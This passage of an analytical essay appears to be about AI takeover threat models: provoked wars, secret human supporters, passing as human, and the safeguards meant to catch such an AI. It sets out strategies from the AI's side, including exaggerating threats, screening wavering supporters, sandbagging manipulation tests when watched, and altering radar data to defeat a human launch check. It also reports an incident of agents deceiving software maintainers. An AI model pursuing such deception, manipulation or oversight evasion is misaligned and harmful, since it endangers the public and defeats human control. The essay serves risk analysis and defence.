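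This finding is about the survival of the species, and it doesn't rule out an AI starting a nuclear war. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply by the Existential Risk Observatory, says the RAND report treats the second and third routes as serious risks. But the finding does suggest that nuclear war would be an especially bad choice for an AI that wanted control. Scattered groups of people could survive by farming, but an AI would need power stations, chip plants and trained engineers, most of them in or near the places that warheads would hit. RAND makes a similar point about an engineered pandemic, which it expects would "almost certainly" shut down the infrastructure AI now depends on once enough people had died.

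The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND studied the wrong goal, because a conqueror doesn't usually kill the whole population. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in May 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 1 in every 8,000 inhabitants. The objection is right about takeover, but the ratio makes conquest look easier than it was. It leaves out deaths elsewhere in the invasion, and German troops were already fighting in the country. The Germans had also threatened to bomb Utrecht next. The Dutch surrendered largely because of what would happen if they kept fighting, so the example is better evidence for the effect of threats than for the effect of destruction.

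### Would a threat be better than a war?

An AI could also threaten countries directly. *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), a podcast interview with a researcher on AI risk, discusses an AI that threatens mutual destruction with biological weapons while offering technology to countries that collaborate with it. Such an AI would have to reveal itself, so it would already need to be powerful. A lasting threat of war between countries would instead let it stay hidden, because each government would be watching the other.

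Suppose that a long confrontation raises the AI's chance of success to 0.4 if it stays peaceful, because leaders hand over authority and build robots but nobody bombs a data center. If it turns into a war, the chance falls to 0.25, as before. With a 1 in 5 risk of war, the overall chance is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.37, compared with 0.3 with no confrontation and 0.25 with a certain war. On these assumptions, the confrontation would help the AI as long as the risk of war was below two-thirds.

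An AI might not have to create a threat. The United States and China already distrust each other, and an AI that leaders trusted as an adviser could emphasize the more alarming reports. It would be hard to call that advice a lie if the danger was partly real.

But threats don't always stay at the level that suits the AI. The strategist Phillips O'Brien, in *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War* (2026), expects attacks on data centers even in conflicts short of war, as people learn how important these buildings are. Such attacks would remove much of the safety that makes a threat attractive. The side losing the AI race may also decide it can't wait. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a scenario in which China realizes that America will reach superintelligence three months earlier, and has to choose between giving up and doing something drastic, such as striking American data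 centers. An AI that exaggerated its own side's progress to win more resources could provoke such an attack.

Long confrontations can also lead to cooperation. Fear of nuclear war helped to produce the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar agreements on AI, with inspections of data centers and off-switches that governments control jointly. An AI with something to hide could be in more danger from inspections than from military attacks. In *AI 2027*, the AIs avoid this danger by designing the treaty themselves, which would work only if both governments had already stopped checking the AIs' advice with anyone else.

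## Could it be done undetected, and what would make it harder?

Early in a takeover, people could still switch the AI off or replace it with another model, so it would have to hide its plan until they no longer could. Hiding it would be harder because winning supporters and provoking wars both depend on people, who talk, quarrel and keep records.

### How long supporters could keep a secret

Suppose each supporter who knows the plan has a 1% chance per year of exposing it, whether by confessing, boasting or getting arrested. If these chances are independent, the probability that *n* supporters keep the secret for *t* years is 0.99<sup>*n* × *t*</sup>.

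| Supporters who know the plan | Chance it stays secret for one year | For five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | Practically zero |

An AI with 24 well-placed supporters, as in the earlier estimate based on ChatGPT's users, would probably remain undetected for one year but not for five. If all 12,000 sympathizers in the same estimate knew the plan, they would expose it almost at once.

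The 1% is a guess, and the result is very sensitive to it. If each supporter had only a 0.1% chance of exposing the plan in a year, the probability of it staying secret that year would be 0.90 with 100 supporters and 0.37 with 1,000. An AI that made each supporter a tenth as likely to expose the plan could therefore have ten times as many supporters at about the same overall risk.

An AI might avoid detection by choosing supporters carefully and noticing early when one wavered. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about research at AISI, Gausen describes deception games with 16,000 people. The players had an incentive to keep information from their partner if it was an AI, but Gausen considers the AI systems "superhuman" at getting secrets out of them. The same skill would presumably help an AI find out which supporters were about to talk. It would also help investigators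 who used AI to question suspects.

In practice, supporters' chances of talking would not be independent, because supporters share loyalties and read the same news. This makes complete silence more likely than the table shows. For example, a group of 100 might be equally likely to have members who would never talk or members who each have a 2% chance of talking within a year. The average chance per member is still 1%, but the probability that the secret lasts a year rises from 0.37 to 0.57.

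Exposing the plan also stops it only if somebody believes the person who exposes it. A person who told the police that a chatbot had recruited them into a conspiracy might sound mentally ill, especially now that so many people have reported "awakened" chatbots. Messages or payments that an investigator could check would make the story much harder to dismiss.

### Helpers with nothing to confess

The calculation leaves out unwitting helpers, who can't reveal a plan they don't know about. More than 100,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak, and most didn't know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The most damaging leaks came from people who did know, such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed details of the design to the Soviet Union. The Soviets had good reason to keep quiet, so the public learned nothing even from these leaks. A government that discovered a rival's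 AI was plotting might also keep quiet if it thought it could exploit the plot.

An AI would do best, then, to have very few supporters and many unwitting helpers, like the employees of the Russian front research center in Latin America. But even helpers who don't know about the plan leave traces. They sign contracts, receive parcels and are paid from an account that a bank has under some name. They also wonder why their boss never comes to the office. In September 2024, American prosecutors charged two employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT with secretly channeling nearly $10 million to a media company in Tennessee. Several well-known commentators who had made videos for the company said they had known nothing about any Russian money. If so, they couldn't have informed on the scheme, but investigators could still trace the payments.

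An AI's own activity leaves traces too. AISI discovered the July 2026 incident, in which agents tried to deceive real software maintainers, because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. It contained the incident about an hour after discovering it. The activity had apparently gone on for several days by then, so the monitoring was slow, but it didn't depend on any of the targets raising the alarm.

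AISI was running the agents on its own systems and had staff assigned to watch them. A copy of an AI on rented servers would be harder to catch, because the cloud company could see the bill and the volume of traffic but might not know what the computers were doing.

### Can people tell that they are talking to an AI?

An AI that wanted unwitting helpers would often have to pass as human. Researchers usually study this ability with the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), each participant chatted by text with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. A participant who guessed at random would choose the AI half the time.

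When researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular human character, participants asked to pick the human chose it over the actual person 73% of the time. An open model, Llama 3.1, managed 56% with the same instructions. Without a character to play, GPT-4.5 fell to 36% and Llama to 38%. Benjamin Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out for themselves what that takes. An AI acting for its own purposes would need to work it out, but this is probably not much of an obstacle for newer models, which can read about the experiment.

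Longer conversations may not make an AI easier to detect. According to PsyPost, the researchers repeated the test with 205 new participants, 15-minute chats and a newer model, GPT-5. UC San Diego reports that models can pass as human in chats of that length too. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) tested whether people could tell AI-written group discussions from real ones, and found that the AI-written ones were not significantly easier to spot when they were longer.

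Shared knowledge seems to help a little. Students at the university did slightly better than people recruited online, possibly because they could ask about life on campus. But *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested this idea in Finland, where the researchers expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges there did no better than chance. They were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

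Humans did best in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where people in group chats told humans from AI with 72% accuracy. The AI systems' messages were more than three times as long as the humans' messages, which may have made them easier to recognize, but an AI could easily write shorter ones.

All these participants knew that an AI might be present and were trying to find it. People answering a job advertisement usually aren't looking for one, so they would probably be worse at spotting it. But an impostor with a real job has to avoid mistakes for months, and colleagues may suggest a video call or lunch. Even so, the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review from December, mentions state-linked groups that used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. People ran those schemes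 and could presumably step in when the job required a human.

### Asking the AI directly

People who suspect they are talking to an AI can ask whether they are. *RealityTest* (2026), an AISI study, examined how people ask and whether models tell the truth. In a representative British survey of 503 people, 63% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service.

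The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI. Only 31% of the replies asked this directly. Others asked whether the speaker was married, suggested a video call, or tried a trick such as telling the speaker to ignore all previous instructions and provide a pancake recipe. Direct questions were rarest in situations involving deception, such as fake dating profiles, perhaps because people didn't want to offend a real match.

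The researchers gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and no instructions about whether to reveal that it was an AI. When asked directly, the 17 text models clearly admitted it between 8% and 92% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, while GPT-4o's was 13%. The wording of the question made more difference than the choice of model.

The AI Security Institute found that even the models that had been most open about being AI admitted it only 3% to 27% of the time once the sentence "Never say you are AI" was added to their instructions. If people in doubt ask directly 31% of the time, the most open model would tell about 29% of them the truth without that sentence (0.31 × 0.92) and at most about 8% with it (0.31 × 0.27). The true figures would be a little higher, because some indirect questions would also produce an admission.

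The study shows that a speaker's denial that it is an AI is almost no evidence that it is human. It doesn't show that any of the models hides what it is for reasons of its own, because they were following instructions to play a role.

### How influence campaigns come to light

Investigators usually expose an influence campaign by finding signs of organization, such as accounts that share devices or payment methods, post at the same times, or promote the same obscure website. They seldom expose one because a message sounds artificial. Tips and insiders have also exposed campaigns. In 2020, after a tip from the FBI, Facebook removed the accounts of Peace Data, a fake news site with Russian backing that had hired real freelance journalists. In 2015 the Russian journalist Lyudmila Savchuk took a job at a "troll factory" in Saint Petersburg, where staff posted under false names all day, and then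 told the press about it.

An AI running a campaign by itself would avoid some of these risks, because it would have no office for a journalist to infiltrate and no bored employees. But if it used a commercial model, the company that owned the model could read what it wrote, as OpenAI did with the operators of the front research center. An AI running on its own hardware would not have this problem.

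The record is biased toward clumsy campaigns because it leaves out the ones investigators never found. The moderators of the Reddit forum learned about the University of Zurich's disguised accounts only because the researchers told them. Those accounts were few and had no connection to a wider operation, so there was little organization to notice.

Investigators who discover a campaign may still not trace it to the AI behind it. They would probably delete the accounts and look for a responsible government, because governments have run most of the campaigns they have seen. They might well blame one that wasn't involved, and if that government was already a rival, the mistake would worsen relations.

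### Why a war is harder to hide

Provoking a war is harder to hide than quietly recruiting supporters, which doesn't produce any event that needs explaining. After a war breaks out, intelligence agencies, journalists and eventually historians all try to find out who started it. If a forgery helped provoke the war, the side that believed it will still have it, along with records of who passed it on.

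These investigations take too long. After the explosion at Mukden in September 1931, the League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton, a British politician. Its report, which rejected Japan's claim to have acted in self-defense, came out more than a year after the explosion. By then Japan had set up a puppet state in Manchuria, and it left the League rather than give up the territory.

Delay would be enough for an AI that needed only a few weeks of confusion, but one that wanted years of wartime factory-building would still be vulnerable when the investigators reported. Governments might also help the AI by accident, since few leaders want to admit that a fake message led them into a war.

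Recruiting supporters is easier to hide than provoking a war, which attracts far more attention at once. But recruitment is slow, and the total risk of exposure grows every year. An AI that did both would face both risks, since an investigation into the war could lead to its helpers.

### Testing models for manipulation

The obvious first safeguard is to test whether a model is good at manipulating people before releasing it. Gausen describes five ways to measure this, roughly from cheapest to most expensive: checking whether the model refuses to manipulate, having it talk to a simulated user, asking experts to attack it, studying real conversations after release, and running randomized trials with people.

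Testers mostly use the first two because they can repeat them for every new version. But a simulated user is only another model. It can show that a chatbot produces persuasive-looking arguments, but not whether a person would believe them. That depends on who the person is, what they already think and how long they have been talking to the chatbot. Trials with people test this much better, though they take longer and recruit strangers. No large trial has measured a model's influence on an engineer who has worked with it every day for a year.

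In its trials, Google DeepMind (2026) also counts how often a model uses manipulative tactics. This helps spot careless training, but a misaligned AI could avoid such tactics, or deliberately do badly at changing people's minds, whenever it thought somebody was watching. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes all such evaluations less informative.

### What the companies track

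Some developers commit in advance to extra safeguards when a model reaches a certain level of ability. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced such a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps it. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that one could reasonably expect additional harm on a severe scale. The company may then release the model only if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

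The framework calls this threshold exploratory and gives no figure for a "substantial" change, so it is unclear whether a 12-point effect on a political opinion would count. A more serious weakness is that the framework treats manipulation as misuse, meaning harm by people who abuse the model. It therefore requires safeguards against manipulation before a model is released to the public, but not before the company's own staff use it, even though the staff might be the most valuable people to manipulate in a takeover.

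Another part of Google DeepMind's framework covers misaligned models. It tracks whether a model understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, to get around basic oversight. It also applies to risky uses inside the company. An AI that persuaded its overseers to give it more access might fall under this part. But the framework doesn't connect the two parts, so a test of persuasion wouldn't automatically count as evidence about loss of control.

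Google DeepMind also recommends only moderate security for manipulative models, arguing that the harm would come slowly and society could defend itself. That is reasonable for mass propaganda, but not for persuading a few well-placed people. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version of the framework an improvement overall but objects that it still relies on the company's internal judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

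OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks the company tracks. In the first framework, the top level for persuasion was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations.

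This is defensible for election propaganda, which acts slowly and which opponents can answer. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, agrees that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but doesn't think this excuses the company from tracking the risk. He also asked OpenAI's model o3 about the company's reasoning, and its response described the reasoning as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing".

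Mowshowitz seems to have the better argument about takeover. If an AI persuaded a handful of people to give it lasting control, no one could remedy that, even if the persuasion had taken months. Persuasion is also easier to measure than it seemed in early 2025, because researchers have since run several very large experiments on it.

### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if they impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm or have already done so. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

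The ban gives companies a strong reason not to build manipulative products, but its fines would do little to deter an AI with aims of its own. A regulator would also have to notice the manipulation and link it to significant harm, and an unwitting helper who is paid well to deliver a parcel hasn't obviously suffered any. Most importantly for the war route, the act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so an AI that advises generals could be outside the law altogether.

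In July 2025, the EU published a separate code of practice on how developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can meet their duties under the act. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks the code requires them to assess, along with loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Meta refused, but it is still bound by the act's duties, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

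OpenAI's official documents cover manipulation again, apparently because of the code. In May 2026 the company published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with the code and with a Californian law, though OpenAI (2026) described the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. The new framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets out three levels of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, because OpenAI's approach "remains exploratory". The company thinks it can best deal with many of these risks by monitoring how people use a model after release.

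Monitoring is a sensible way to catch propagandists, who have to use the product to do any harm. It wouldn't help if a model manipulated its developers before release, or if somebody ran a copy on their own computers. The examples in OpenAI's definition are all campaigns aimed at public opinion, such as influence operations and election interference, and none involves an AI misleading a single official. An AI that blackmailed the official would be covered, though, because OpenAI counts extortion by a model as loss of control.

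### Labels and live warnings

Since August 2026, the AI Act has also required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. California has had a narrower law since 2019, aimed at bots that mislead people in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

Honest companies will mostly comply with laws that require AI systems to be labeled, which should reduce everyday confusion in customer service. But fraudsters will not comply, and neither would an AI trying to recruit people under a false name. The laws may even make deception slightly easier, because if most AI systems carry a label, people may become more confident that a speaker without one is human.

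A label also doesn't protect people who already know they are talking to an AI. The voters in the election experiments knew, and many still changed their minds. People also love companion apps even though they know the companion is an AI.

Warnings about what an AI is trying to do may work better. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* reports an experiment in which 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some of them used an interface that flagged manipulative messages during the conversation, highlighted the manipulative wording and explained what the AI might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs shifted 78% less toward the AI's aim than those of people who got no warnings. They also rated the AI as less ethical and less reliable.

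The effect is impressive, but the researchers had written the hidden aim themselves, and a real warning system would have to discover that aim itself. The interface also looks for emotional tactics such as flattery, so it could miss the reasonable-sounding bad advice that worked in the experiments with secretly biased advisers. The design of the warnings also matters. In early interviews with 12 people, hardly anyone used a panel that listed every tactic used so far, because it was overwhelming. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which people recognized that advice was biased but followed it anyway, sometimes because they felt more pressure to.

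The warning system also has to be independent of the AI it monitors, because a second copy of the same model might share that AI's aims, or at least its blind spots.

### Checking intelligence before acting on it

The best safeguard against a provoked war is probably the oldest one, confirming an alarming report with another source. But it can be hard to tell whether the sources are really separate. Curveball, the Iraqi defector who made up the story of Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories, was the source of almost 100 American intelligence reports. An official who saw several of them might easily have thought that several people were saying the same thing. German intelligence controlled access to Curveball, so American intelligence officers had not properly questioned him themselves before the invasion.

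Channels that all rely on one AI model would not be separate either. A government could reduce the risk by using systems from different developers and keeping at least one channel that doesn't depend on AI, such as sending an officer to look. This costs money and takes time, and a government that fears losing the advantage of striking first may think it can't wait.

Governments can also agree to allow surveillance flights, as in the Treaty on Open Skies, under which members could fly unarmed observation planes over one another's territory. Such flights would make it much harder to trick one country into believing that another was massing troops. But the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, so the two countries with the most nuclear weapons no longer have this protection.

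### Hotlines

A direct line lets a government deny a false report before its rival acts on it. Moscow and Washington used theirs during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, which followed the false Soviet warning. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviets over the line that American planes were heading there only to investigate. Without the message, the Soviets might have thought the United States was joining the war. Senior Indian and Pakistani officers used their countries' military hotline on May 10, 2025, to agree to stop fighting.

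A call between rival governments can only help if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. A government planning an attack would also deny it, so a call helps most if the caller can offer something to check, such as access for an inspector or an order to pull troops back.

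An intruder who got onto a hotline could also use a convincing fake voice to make a threat. The hotline between Moscow and Washington avoids this risk because it carries written messages rather than speech, but both sides still have to protect the equipment and be able to confirm who sent a message.

### Keeping nuclear launch in human hands

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a statement of principle and gave neither country a way to check what the other had built into its command system.

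Human control protects against an AI that launches missiles by itself, and sometimes against a faulty warning. On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing.

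An AI that wanted to deceive someone in Petrov's position would know these reasons for doubt and try to remove them. It could report a more plausible number of missiles, build a long record of accurate warnings, and alter the radar data. The officer would still make the decision, but would be much less likely to get it right. Officers need enough time and at least one source the AI can't alter if they are to doubt what it tells them.
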